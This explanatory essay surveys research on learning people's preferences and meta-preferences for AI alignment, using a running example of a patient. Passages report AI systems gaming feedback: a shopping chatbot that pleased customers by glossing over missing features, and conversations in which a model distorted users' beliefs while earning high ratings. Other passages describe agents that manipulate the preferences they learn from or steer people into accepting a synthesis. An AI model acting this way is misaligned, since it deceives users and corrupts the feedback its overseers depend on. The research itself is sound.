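An older project let people build one system from their rules and another from their comparisons, then choose between them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients helped design an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go. Twenty-three participants started and 15 finished.

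Each participant first made 40–50 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they had last received food. The researchers fitted weights to these choices with a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry. In the next session, participants wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to the same features, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then made another 50–100 choices to retrain the model learned from the first choices.

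Finally, participants answered 50 new comparisons, and the researchers showed them both models as graphs without revealing which was which. They went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model as the better representation of their beliefs, and five chose their own rules. Even if the two were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time with 15 people.

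For the 14 participants with complete data, the learned model predicted 83% of the new choices on average, compared with 78% for the rules. It was more accurate for ten people and less accurate for three, with one tie. But the test used comparisons, which the learned model had been trained on, and for many participants that model was also the more recent of the two.

Writing rules also influenced the comparisons. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing a rule, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, and then tried to apply this in the next round of comparisons. The final learned model therefore reflected a principle the volunteer had worked out while writing rules, so its success doesn't show that comparisons work better without principles.

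Participants' reasons for choosing are more informative than the vote. Lee and colleagues describe a staff member at a recipient organisation who kept his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his choices, while the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. The other four people who kept their rules objected to patterns in the learned model, such as always giving larger organisations more points.

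One of the charity's own staff made the opposite choice. When she compared options, she thought about practical matters such as travel time, but when she wrote rules, she thought about poverty and income. She liked her rules because they pushed her beyond everyday concerns, but she chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She and the man who kept his rules both acted on a meta-preference about which of their judgements should count, and neither could have settled that question using the accuracy figures.

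The final algorithm combined all 23 people's models, most of them learned from comparisons. Each model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm gave points for each rank and added them up, with some groups getting more votes than others. The researchers ran it on 1,760 past donations and measured inequality on a scale from 0 (every organisation gets the same number) to 100 (one organisation gets everything). Inequality fell from 68 under the charity's human dispatchers to 42, without hurting efficiency. This supports building the algorithm with the people it affects, but is little evidence on whether they should build it through rules or comparisons.

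### Principles for everyone

The food charity's participants knew their own positions, and a volunteer who dislikes driving has a reason to favour short trips. The philosopher John Rawls proposed removing this kind of bias with a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for society without knowing what position they will occupy. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried the idea with 2,508 people across five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*.

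Participants played a game in which they harvested trees for a bonus. Each participant had one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense, and bots posing as people had the other three. An AI assistant could follow one of two principles, either helping the worst-off players or collecting as many trees as possible by helping players in the densest fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

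In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than people who knew their field. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The exception was a study of 235 people that labelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the outcomes, without describing the principles. People may need to see a principle in words to think about it as a principle.

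After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The test was whether people kept a principle that had helped them before but would now help others instead. The second study had enough such people to compare the two principles:

| Original principle | Kept it after choosing behind the veil | Kept it after choosing with knowledge of their field |
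|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

So the veil made one principle last longer but not the other. Many people who knew they had a sparse field probably chose to help the worst-off because they would benefit, and dropped the principle once they no longer did. People behind the veil had less reason to choose selfishly. People who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were also more likely to keep it. If this explanation is right, one person may hold a principle stably while another holds the same principle only as long as it benefits them, and a developer would have to ask about their reasons to tell them apart.

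"Lasting" here means lasting a few minutes, because the average session took about 11 minutes. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping a principle. Two of the smaller studies found no significant difference in how often people kept their principle. The assistant was a scripted part of the game, so the studies tested a way of choosing principles rather than of training a model on them.

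The veil also has a disadvantage when a person's position gives her relevant experience as well as a selfish interest. If the patient chose a rule for all patients before knowing her own diagnosis, she would be impartial, but she wouldn't yet know what it is like to wait for scan results.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot asked what people had paid attention to when they made meaningful choices of their own, and summarised each answer on a card. The cards are more specific than a word like "honesty". One describes matching what you say to the strength of the evidence, another choosing words that won't be misunderstood, and a third saying what feels true to you.

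Participants then saw pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. The wiser value may capture what was really important about the other, or balance it against something else. The patient might start with "tell me the truth" and later prefer "tell me what I need for a decision, when I can still act on it". The new value is wiser by this definition if it covers everything she cared about in the old one.

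About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the overall result was fair even if other people hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers hadn't told anyone who the experts were.

These approval rates are weaker evidence than they look because the chatbot wrote the cards, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people might accept a well-written card that is only roughly right. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model for later work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, still described such structured approaches to values as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

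### Who writes the principles?

Developers have used models to compare answers according to written principles since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced the method as Constitutional AI. Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles themselves.

In 2023, Anthropic asked the public to help write principles for an AI model, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed statements on an online platform and voted on one another's, and those with the broadest support became the constitution. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and was about equally capable. Klingefjord and colleagues object that votes for such statements don't reveal shared values. The results included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", and people who agree on the second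 may want quite different things.

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach, collecting judgements about cases and working back to principles. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might disagree, and explained their rankings. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification for its models, so the participants never had to read the Spec. The researchers then compared the two sets of rankings.

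The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI points out that the model had previously been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to propose changes where people and the model disagreed. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance people would place on an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and postponing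 or rejecting others.

OpenAI didn't show the final proposed rules to the participants. It acknowledges that it could only know whether a rule matches what they meant by asking them about the rule and its effects. The rules are OpenAI's interpretation of the participants' judgements about cases, and the participants might not endorse them. Showing them the rules would have been feasible, since OpenAI had already run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

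OpenAI's reasons for not simply adopting the crowd's preferences also show what people can miss when they judge single cases. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone might approve of an answer to one political request without considering that the same permission could let others run large-scale manipulation campaigns. People can take such effects into account only if someone asks them about the general rule.

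The Model Spec remains OpenAI's own document. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and revises it as it learns from users and public feedback. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, again written mainly by its own staff. The public can influence both documents but can't approve or veto them. When a developer says its model follows human values, a small group of employees has made most of the higher-order judgements behind that claim.

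### Criteria written for each question

A rubric with separate criteria for each prompt can be less vague than general principles, but people may not know their criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of nine professionals who build software on language models, found that participants revised their criteria as they graded answers. They needed criteria to grade, but grading showed them what their criteria should be. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

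Criteria drift can be an improvement, even though it looks like unreliability in a retest. The patient might not think to ask for a list of next steps until she sees an answer that leaves them out. If she then adds this to her rubric, she has discovered something she wanted. The lesson is to let people see several answers before they write criteria, and to regrade the earlier answers using the revised criteria.

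OpenAI's 2025 survey followed the first part of this advice. After ranking four answers, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the results into rubrics for 986 prompts, with about 15 criteria each. Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, according to one criterion, and should include relevant Islamic context, according to another.

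To score an answer, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. The contribution is

average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

Because of the fourth root, a criterion's contribution rises slowly with the number of people who support it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of +6, it contributes 6 × 2, or 12 points. If one person writes a criterion and rates it +10, it contributes 10. A single enthusiast can therefore have almost as much influence as 16 people who moderately agree.

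Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version of each rubric. They used language models and human review to merge similar criteria and keep up to four highly rated ones that didn't conflict. In this version every criterion counts equally.

To test the rubrics, 982 people ranked new sets of three answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new.

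| | Full rubric | Short rubric | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with one person's choice between two answers | a little over 60% | a little over 60% | 50% |
| Agreement with the group's average ranking | 75% | 76% | 50% |

The rubrics were much better at predicting the group's average than at predicting an individual. They could help a developer who wants one default for everybody, but they would often be wrong about what a particular patient wants.

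The short rubric did as well as the full one, although it ignored how strongly people felt about the criteria it kept. The ratings were still useful because they had helped to select those criteria. But once Hitzig and colleagues had a few compatible criteria that people cared about, equal weights were good enough for this test. This should reassure anyone who doubts that people can put a sensible number on how much honesty matters, though the weights could still decide the result in a hard case where two criteria conflict.

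The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of the time both among returning participants, who had helped to produce the criteria, and among new participants, who had never seen them. This suggests the criteria weren't just a record of one group's passing opinions. But the returning participants ranked new answers and didn't rate the criteria again, so the study can't show how stable each person's criteria were.

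The answers in the test also differed in ways that made agreement easier. A language model had rewritten one of the three to meet more of the criteria, and people agreed with the scores more often when the gap between two answers was large. Hitzig and colleagues present the rubrics as a tool for examining models and the disagreements between people. They did not test what happens when a model trains on the rubrics.

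Most rubrics don't come from the public. For another test of whether its models follow the Spec, OpenAI used language models to help write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. OpenAI found that the grader judged answers more accurately when it had a rubric explaining what mattered in each case as well as the Spec, although the Spec should in principle be enough. Somebody therefore still has to decide how each principle applies.

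### Approval now and approval later

Comparisons usually record what people think of an answer as soon as they have read it. A developer could instead ask people once they know what the answer led to. Their later judgement is still about a particular case, but the decision to trust it over the earlier one is a higher-order judgement about procedure.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings made in hindsight, using settings such as a chatbot that advises shoppers. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, it learned to please customers by glossing over whether a product had the features they needed. Customers were satisfied until they found out what they had bought. The researchers then showed raters a simulation of the consequences before they gave a rating. The raters in training were language models, but the researchers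 tested the finished systems on people. Those who used the system trained on hindsight were more likely to get what they needed, and rated it higher once they knew the outcome.

A shopping test has a clear right answer because the customer has said which features matter. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret but closer to the patient's situation. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. They looked for cases where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. For example, someone might ask whether their partner is manipulative and get a confident yes after telling only their side of the story.

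Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with more potential for such harm. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favour those conversations. Users gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs of actual harm, namely that they had adopted the model's value judgements or had acted on its advice and regretted it.

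Users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, were an exception and continued to give high ratings. This seriously limits how well hindsight can correct for momentary approval, because people can revise their opinion of an answer only if they learn what was wrong with it. If a vague prognosis leads the patient to put off a decision until it is too late, she may never find out that a blunter answer would have given her the choice, and a year later she could rate the answer as highly as she did that night.

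## How could a learner use several levels of judgement when none is fully trusted?

A learner could treat every judgement as evidence that may be wrong, check judgements at one level against those at another, and ask the person again when the judgements conflict. Researchers have sketched several such designs, all of which need a way to tell which of a person's choices were mistakes. A learner can't work that out from the choices alone.

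### Why choices are not enough

Suppose a developer knew which answer the patient would choose in every possible situation. The developer still couldn't work out what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person as a combination of two parts. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and the planner turns those scores into actions, with all the biases and errors that this involves. An observer sees only what the two parts produce together. For example, here are two explanations of a patient who always picks the reassuring answer:

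- Reassurance scores 1, bluntness scores 0, and she picks the higher score.
- Reassurance scores 0, bluntness scores 1, and she picks the lower score.

Both explanations predict the same choices, but a system that tried to give her what she wants would have to do opposite things depending on which is true. A milder version of the second explanation is quite plausible, in which she wants the truth but fear makes her choose against it. The full version sounds absurd, since few people reliably choose what they like less.

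The same problem affects reward models. In the Boltzmann version of the Bradley–Terry formula, choices reveal only the product of β (how reliably the person picks the better option) and the gap between the scores. If the patient picks reassurance 80% of the time, the product is 1.39. A β of 1 with a gap of 1.39 points in favour of reassurance fits this as well as a β of −1 with the same gap in favour of bluntness. Developers rule out the second reading by making β positive before they look at the data, which assumes that people tend to choose what they want.

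Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behaviour. Their one-line proof combines the reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as scientists often do, doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the scores and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are among the simplest. One is that the patient wants nothing and just acts. Another is that she always wants to do exactly what she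 does, so she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify how much fear distorts her choices and on which nights. This last step is an informal argument, not a proof, and the whole comparison assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

A learner therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them about one another all the time, and often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests.

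The patient supplies a normative assumption when she says that her choices on frightened nights were lapses. If she calls them lapses on Monday and sensible decisions on Thursday, the learner has to reverse its account of what she wants, even though her choices haven't changed. This is why the reliability of higher-order judgements matters. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of questions, and conclude that a learner can't simply adopt a person's own view of how rational she is.

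Her statement is also behaviour, so in principle it has the same problem as her choices. A perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. The developer has to assume that she is at least trying to describe herself accurately, and this assumption is reasonable but can't be learned from the data.

The missing assumption could also come from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who suggest treating apparent irrationality as the sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner that did this would give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. It would discount a hurried choice the patient made when she was exhausted, but it might overvalue one she reached after lying awake for three hours.

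A learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and calling rather than folding. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation was right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below half. But whoever read the code would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really meant that, and nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

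### Combining preferences from different levels

In 2019, Armstrong proposed a research agenda that builds on this last idea. It looks for preferences in the way people think about their options. Its basic unit is a partial preference, which compares situations that differ in only one respect, such as hearing a prognosis tonight or tomorrow. The proposal has roughly four steps:

1. Collect a person's partial preferences and estimate how strongly she holds each one. The questions should be short, because a long or strange scenario could create the preference it is supposed to uncover.
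2. Sort the preferences into those about the world, those about the kind of person she wants to be, those about her other preferences, and those about the method of combining them all.
3. Use her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to.
4. Add up the weighted preferences to get a single score for any outcome.

Her preferences about the method can change the last two steps. For example, she might want her considered views to count for more than her passing wishes. To avoid loops, each meta-preference can refer only to preferences at lower levels.

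Suppose comfort starts with a weight of 4 for the patient and honesty with a weight of 3. If she strongly wishes that comfort mattered less to her, the learner might halve its weight to 2, and honesty would outweigh it. If the wish is faint, the learner might reduce the weight by only a tenth, to 3.6, and comfort would still outweigh honesty. Under the agenda, then, a weak meta-preference doesn't have to override a strong desire, unlike in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where the learner lets higher-order preferences override lower ones. But the result depends on how far a wish of a given strength should reduce a weight, and no experiment on stated weights has measured that.

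Steiner raised a more basic doubt in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, which is that people aren't reliable about the principles for combining preferences. He thinks the agenda would work well if they were, but they often say things about such principles that would be disastrous if a system acted on them. Adding more steps of reasoning about preferences to an AI system he already distrusts makes him trust it less.

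Steiner offers no measurements, and retest evidence gives little reason to think people are less consistent about general values than about particular cases. But his objection is more about consequences than consistency. The patient might say every week that the system should follow whatever she decided when she was calm. If she made that decision before she knew her diagnosis, following it could go badly however often she repeats that instruction.

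He also objects that the agenda relies on many separate answers, each given without memory of the others, when a single explicit model of the person could make them consistent. He suspects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand before larger models with more computing power and fewer of these features did better.

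Another critic, Wei Dai, worried that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. For example, someone might be certain that the system should ignore any evidence against his religion or political party. Armstrong replied that he would then give the ordinary preferences more weight than the meta-preferences, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that are ignorant but confident. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are ignorant. The person himself won't, so the standard has to come from outside, which limits how far the result can be called his own view.

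Dai also pointed out that some people want to work out their values by doing philosophy. A system that respected this wish would have to know how to do philosophy well, which is much harder than adding up weights. The patient, for example, might ask the system to "do whatever I would decide if I thought it through properly". To follow that instruction, the system would need a theory of what proper thinking is.

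Finally, people may reject the result just because a machine produced it. The patient may well disagree if a system tells her, "This is what you really want." Armstrong suggested involving people in building the synthesis to make them more likely to accept it. He also considered letting the system subtly steer them towards accepting it, if the designers were confident that this was safe. One reader asked why the system shouldn't let people change the result instead. That seems better, because the patient's "no" is also a judgement, and steering her out of it removes evidence that the synthesis was wrong.

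### Feedback at every level

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, assumes that every kind of feedback is sometimes wrong. His model is how people learn a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, the grammar rules adults can state have exceptions, and adults sometimes correct a child wrongly. No text or rulebook defines correct English, yet almost everyone learns to speak it. He thinks an AI system could similarly learn how it ought to behave from examples, rules and corrections that each contain errors.

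One tool for this is virtual evidence. The developer specifies how strongly a piece of feedback supports a conclusion but doesn't fix how confident the learner should end up. Suppose the learner begins with even odds on whether the patient wants blunt answers. Her rule counts as 9 to 1 in favour, which raises the probability to 90%. She then chooses reassurance three times, and each choice counts as 2 to 1 against. The odds are now

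9 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 9/8

which is a probability of about 53%. The rule was strong evidence, but later evidence could still outweigh it. Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the three choices have independent errors. If all three came from the same bad night and were worth only one independent choice, the odds would be 9/2 and the probability about 82%.

Demski wants learners to be able to reinterpret feedback as well as treat it as uncertain, because they may have misunderstood what it means. For example, a system might discover that someone's ratings are worse just before lunch, or that she sometimes uses "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad". When the patient says, "I don't want to know," the learner should allow that she may mean "not tonight".

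Specifying how the system should learn to interpret feedback leads to a regress. If the developer can't write down the right values, the system can learn them from people, but the developer then has to specify how it should learn and may get that wrong. The system could learn that too, but the developer would have to specify how, and so on. Each step seems to help, because people can give useful feedback at each level, but there is always a higher level that nobody has checked.

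Demski proposes using one learner for all the levels, so that what it learns at one level also applies at the others. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up, explains that this sharing is essential because people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels. If the levels above those remained highly uncertain, it would be almost impossible to learn anything below. The patient can say which answer she prefers and that her late-night ratings deserve less weight, but she is unlikely to have a view on how the system should learn whose ratings deserve less weight. With sharing, the system could apply a lesson from the lower levels, such as "people are less reliable when they are exhausted", to its own methods of interpreting her.

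Demski adapts a device called a quantilizer to show that this might be possible. A quantilizer limits the damage from a faulty score by taking a set of outputs that are probably safe, ranking them by score, and picking at random from the top few per cent. Suppose one in 1,000 of the answers that a careful doctor might write would be disastrous. Picking at random from the top 10% raises the risk to at most one in 100, even if the score ranks every disastrous answer at the top. A system that always took the highest-scoring answer could pick a disastrous one every time.

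A quantilizer needs a score, a source of fairly safe outputs and a percentage. In Demski's design, earlier quantilizers choose these inputs. Each one produces a package containing an answer, plus a score, a safe source and a percentage for later quantilizers to use. The process repeats until another round would no longer change the mix of packages, so the regress ends there. Feedback can count for or against particular packages whether it is about an answer, a way of scoring answers or a way of scoring scores.

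Demski lists several problems with this attempt, the most serious being that it doesn't really allow reinterpretation. Someone still has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system's beliefs, and that translation is permanent. If the system later learned that the patient's "no" meant "not tonight", it couldn't correct what it had concluded from her earlier answers. At the top of the tree, harmful packages in the starting mix could also introduce subtle bugs into later ones and then disappear, leaving nothing for feedback to remove. In a later post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he revises the model and says he has begun to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

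Even a design without these faults would depend on people giving good feedback at high levels, where they may overlook things that a concrete case would make obvious. The patient might approve of "discount anything I say when I'm upset" without realising that it also covers times when she is upset because the system has made a mistake. To reduce this risk, a developer could show her a few affected cases before the system adopts the instruction.

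A learner also probably doesn't need every level. If it has a reasonable idea of what helping someone involves, and can ask when it is unsure, feedback on its answers and on how it interprets them may be enough. Because of the regress, some assumption will always go unchecked, but a developer can choose one that does little harm if it is wrong.

### Systems that change the judgements they learn from

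The learner's answers may also change what the patient thinks, which the discussion so far has left out. A year of soothing replies could make her less willing to hear bad news, and the system would then receive better ratings for soothing her.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goals while pursuing them. Such an agent may manipulate what it learns or refuse to learn at all. For example, if a system expects a patient to rate it higher if she wants comfort than if she wants the truth, it has a reason to ask what she wants when she is most likely to say comfort. Any policy of asking again when judgements conflict faces this problem. Fixing the timing and wording of the questions in advance would help, as would making sure that the system doesn't gain more from one answer than from another.

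*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises a mathematical model of this situation by Carroll and colleagues (2024). The model lets the system's actions change the scores for outcomes, which ordinary models of decision-making keep fixed. Each standard training method then favours the person's preferences at a different time. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, learning from human feedback favours her evaluations after the interaction, and a typical recommender favours whatever engages her at the moment.

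One cautious response is to allow an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that the person might have. Here are some invented scores for the patient:

| What the system does | Her score when calm | Her score when frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a blunt answer | +3 | −1 |
| Gives a reassuring answer | −1 | +3 |
| Gives the main facts and offers to say more tomorrow | +1 | +1 |

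Only the first and last options pass. If she might also become someone who resents any facts she didn't ask for, the last option could fail as well, and the system would have to stay silent. Doing nothing always passes, because the test compares every other option with it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. That could be the worst option for a patient who has to decide before morning.

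Kanwal and Tran prefer to let systems influence people within limits. The system tries to improve a person's wellbeing, but can use only methods that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence: don't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term values.
- Reflective endorsement: act in ways that she will still support when she looks back.
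- Bounded influence: don't change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: don't increase her factual errors about things that affect what she wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants.

Bounded influence shows how such a limit might work. The system compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as ordinary care without the system, and adds up the differences over time:

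total influence = sum of the gaps between her preferences with the system and under the baseline

Suppose that under the baseline she would choose reassurance 80% of the time at each of four weekly checks. With the system, she chooses it 82%, 85%, 89% and 94% of the time. The gaps are 2, 5, 9 and 14 points, which total 30 and would exceed a limit of 20. If the system instead helped her become braver, and the figures fell to 78%, 75%, 71% and 66%, the total would also be 30. The limit would then stop a change she had asked for, unless the developer chose a baseline that already included it.

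Reflective endorsement has the opposite weakness. It evaluates what happened by the preferences she has at the end, so a system could satisfy it by turning her into someone who is grateful for comfort. Bounded influence would rule this out if the change in her preferences were large. Epistemic integrity might also rule it out if the soothing answers had left her with false beliefs about her chances. But a system that only omitted a statistic would leave her beliefs unchanged and so satisfy epistemic integrity.

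Kanwal and Tran chose the five constraints themselves rather than asking people which ones they wanted, and they don't present their list as the only correct one. They also leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their constraints are therefore designers' judgements about how people's preferences are allowed to change. A patient might reasonably reject one of them, for example because she wants to change quickly.

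### Is a preference the right target at any level?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't serve as the target for an AI system with a broad role, partly because people construct them from reasons and values. If so, turning to meta-preferences may not help, since people presumably construct those too. People's preferences also change in ways that more information can't explain. If the patient becomes a different sort of person after a year of illness, her new preferences may be neither better informed nor more rational than her old ones. A system that aims to satisfy her preferences then needs some other basis for choosing between the old and the new.

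They propose that a system should instead follow standards appropriate to its role. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, respects the values behind her requests, and allows those values to develop without manipulating them. The people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards. On this view, the assistant has to learn about what the patient wants in order to do its job well, but the job isn't defined as satisfying her preferences.

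Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do much of this without describing it that way. When annotators compare answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they are usually judging how well each answer meets a standard rather than expressing their personal tastes. This can be enough for a system with a narrow task, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort, but it becomes less adequate as a system takes on more of a person's life.

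Their account also allows for choices in which neither option is better, yet they aren't equally good. The patient may be unsure about frightened nights because honesty and comfort matter to her in ways she can't compare. If so, her changing answers reflect neither a non-attitude nor an error, and repeating the question won't produce a settled preference. A good assistant would explain the choice, leave it to her and accept that she may choose differently next time.

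This approach still depends on reliable judgements about values, because people have to agree on what a good assistant does, but it might make those judgements easier. A panel of patients and doctors could probably agree that a medical assistant should never invent a prognosis, even if none of them could say how much honesty weighs against comfort in their own lives. The approach is weakest in less clear cases, where "respect her values" could mean following her rule or overlooking it on a bad night.

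### Three policies for one patient

The patient says, "Tell me the truth even if it upsets me," and picks the reassuring answer in eight comparisons out of ten. To see what a learner might get wrong, suppose we know how the system should answer her next 100 questions:

- She asks 40 during the day, when she should get the truth.
- She asks 50 on frightened nights when she has nothing to decide before morning, and bad news should wait.
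- She asks 10 on frightened nights when she does have something to decide, such as whether to go to hospital, and she needs the truth at once.

A learner that follows her principle tells her the truth all 100 times. This is the right response to 50 questions and the wrong one to the other 50, which all come on nights when the news could have waited. A learner that follows her choices learns that reassurance scores higher, so it reassures her every time. This is also the right response to 50 questions, but it leaves her uninformed during the day and on the 10 nights when knowing matters most. The totals are equal only because of the numbers chosen here, but the two policies would make different mistakes with any numbers.

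The third policy weighs each judgement by its measured reliability. Suppose retests suggest that the patient departs from her usual answer 5% of the time when stating her rule and 20% of the time when comparing answers. If the learner treats these as error rates, one statement of the rule counts as ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 units of evidence, and one comparison counts as ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4. The rule therefore outweighs two contrary comparisons but not three. She has made eight comparisons in favour of reassurance and two against, and the net six count for 8.3 units. The learner therefore reassures her every time, as if it had ignored the rule.

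The calculation has two flaws. Retests measure whether she gives the same answer again, and she could spend years repeating a rule that lacks a needed exception. The calculation also treats the rule and the comparisons as rival answers to one general question, when each is right in different circumstances. Better estimates of reliability wouldn't fix this, so the learner has to treat the conflict as a sign that something is missing and ask her about it.

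Suppose the system asks her on a calm afternoon, and she says, "At night, wait until morning, unless I have to decide something before then." This rule fits all 100 cases. If the system fails to recognise three of the 10 urgent nights, it still gets 97 cases right. But those three mistakes could do more harm than all 50 of the needlessly blunt answers, and a simple count of errors wouldn't show this. If the system asks on a frightened night instead, she might say, "Just comfort me from now on," and it would be back to getting 50 right.

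| Policy | Daytime (40) | Nights with nothing to decide (50) | Nights with a decision (10) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the principle | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Follow the choices | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Weigh by reliability without asking | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Weigh, then ask when she is calm | 40 | 50 | 7 | 97 |
| Weigh, then ask when she is frightened | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The third policy's advantage comes almost entirely from the question, and the result depends on when the system asks it. The developer could ask the patient several times, showing her both her rule and her choices each time. A reader of Steiner's comments suggested another way to find good questions, which is to work out several plausible interpretations of what someone wants and ask about cases where those interpretations conflict. An urgent night is such a case for the patient, because "always wait until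 morning" and "wait unless I have a decision to make" give different answers. Steiner replied that people can't reliably tell an AI system what they value even with prompting, but he was thinking mainly of decisions about humanity's distant future. A patient is much better placed to answer a question about her own evenings.

If the system asks her at two in the morning whether she wants to hear the bad news now, the question reveals that the news is bad. To avoid this, it would have to ask her beforehand, or ask the same question before every result, including the good ones.

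She may also give a different answer each time, or say that she doesn't know. The system then needs a default, and Kanwal and Tran's idea of keeping her options open suggests one. If nothing depends on the prognosis before morning, the system would wait, because she can still hear it tomorrow but can't forget it once she has heard it. It would also offer to tell her sooner whenever she asks. If she has to decide tonight whether to go to hospital, the system would tell her now, because waiting would take that decision away from her.
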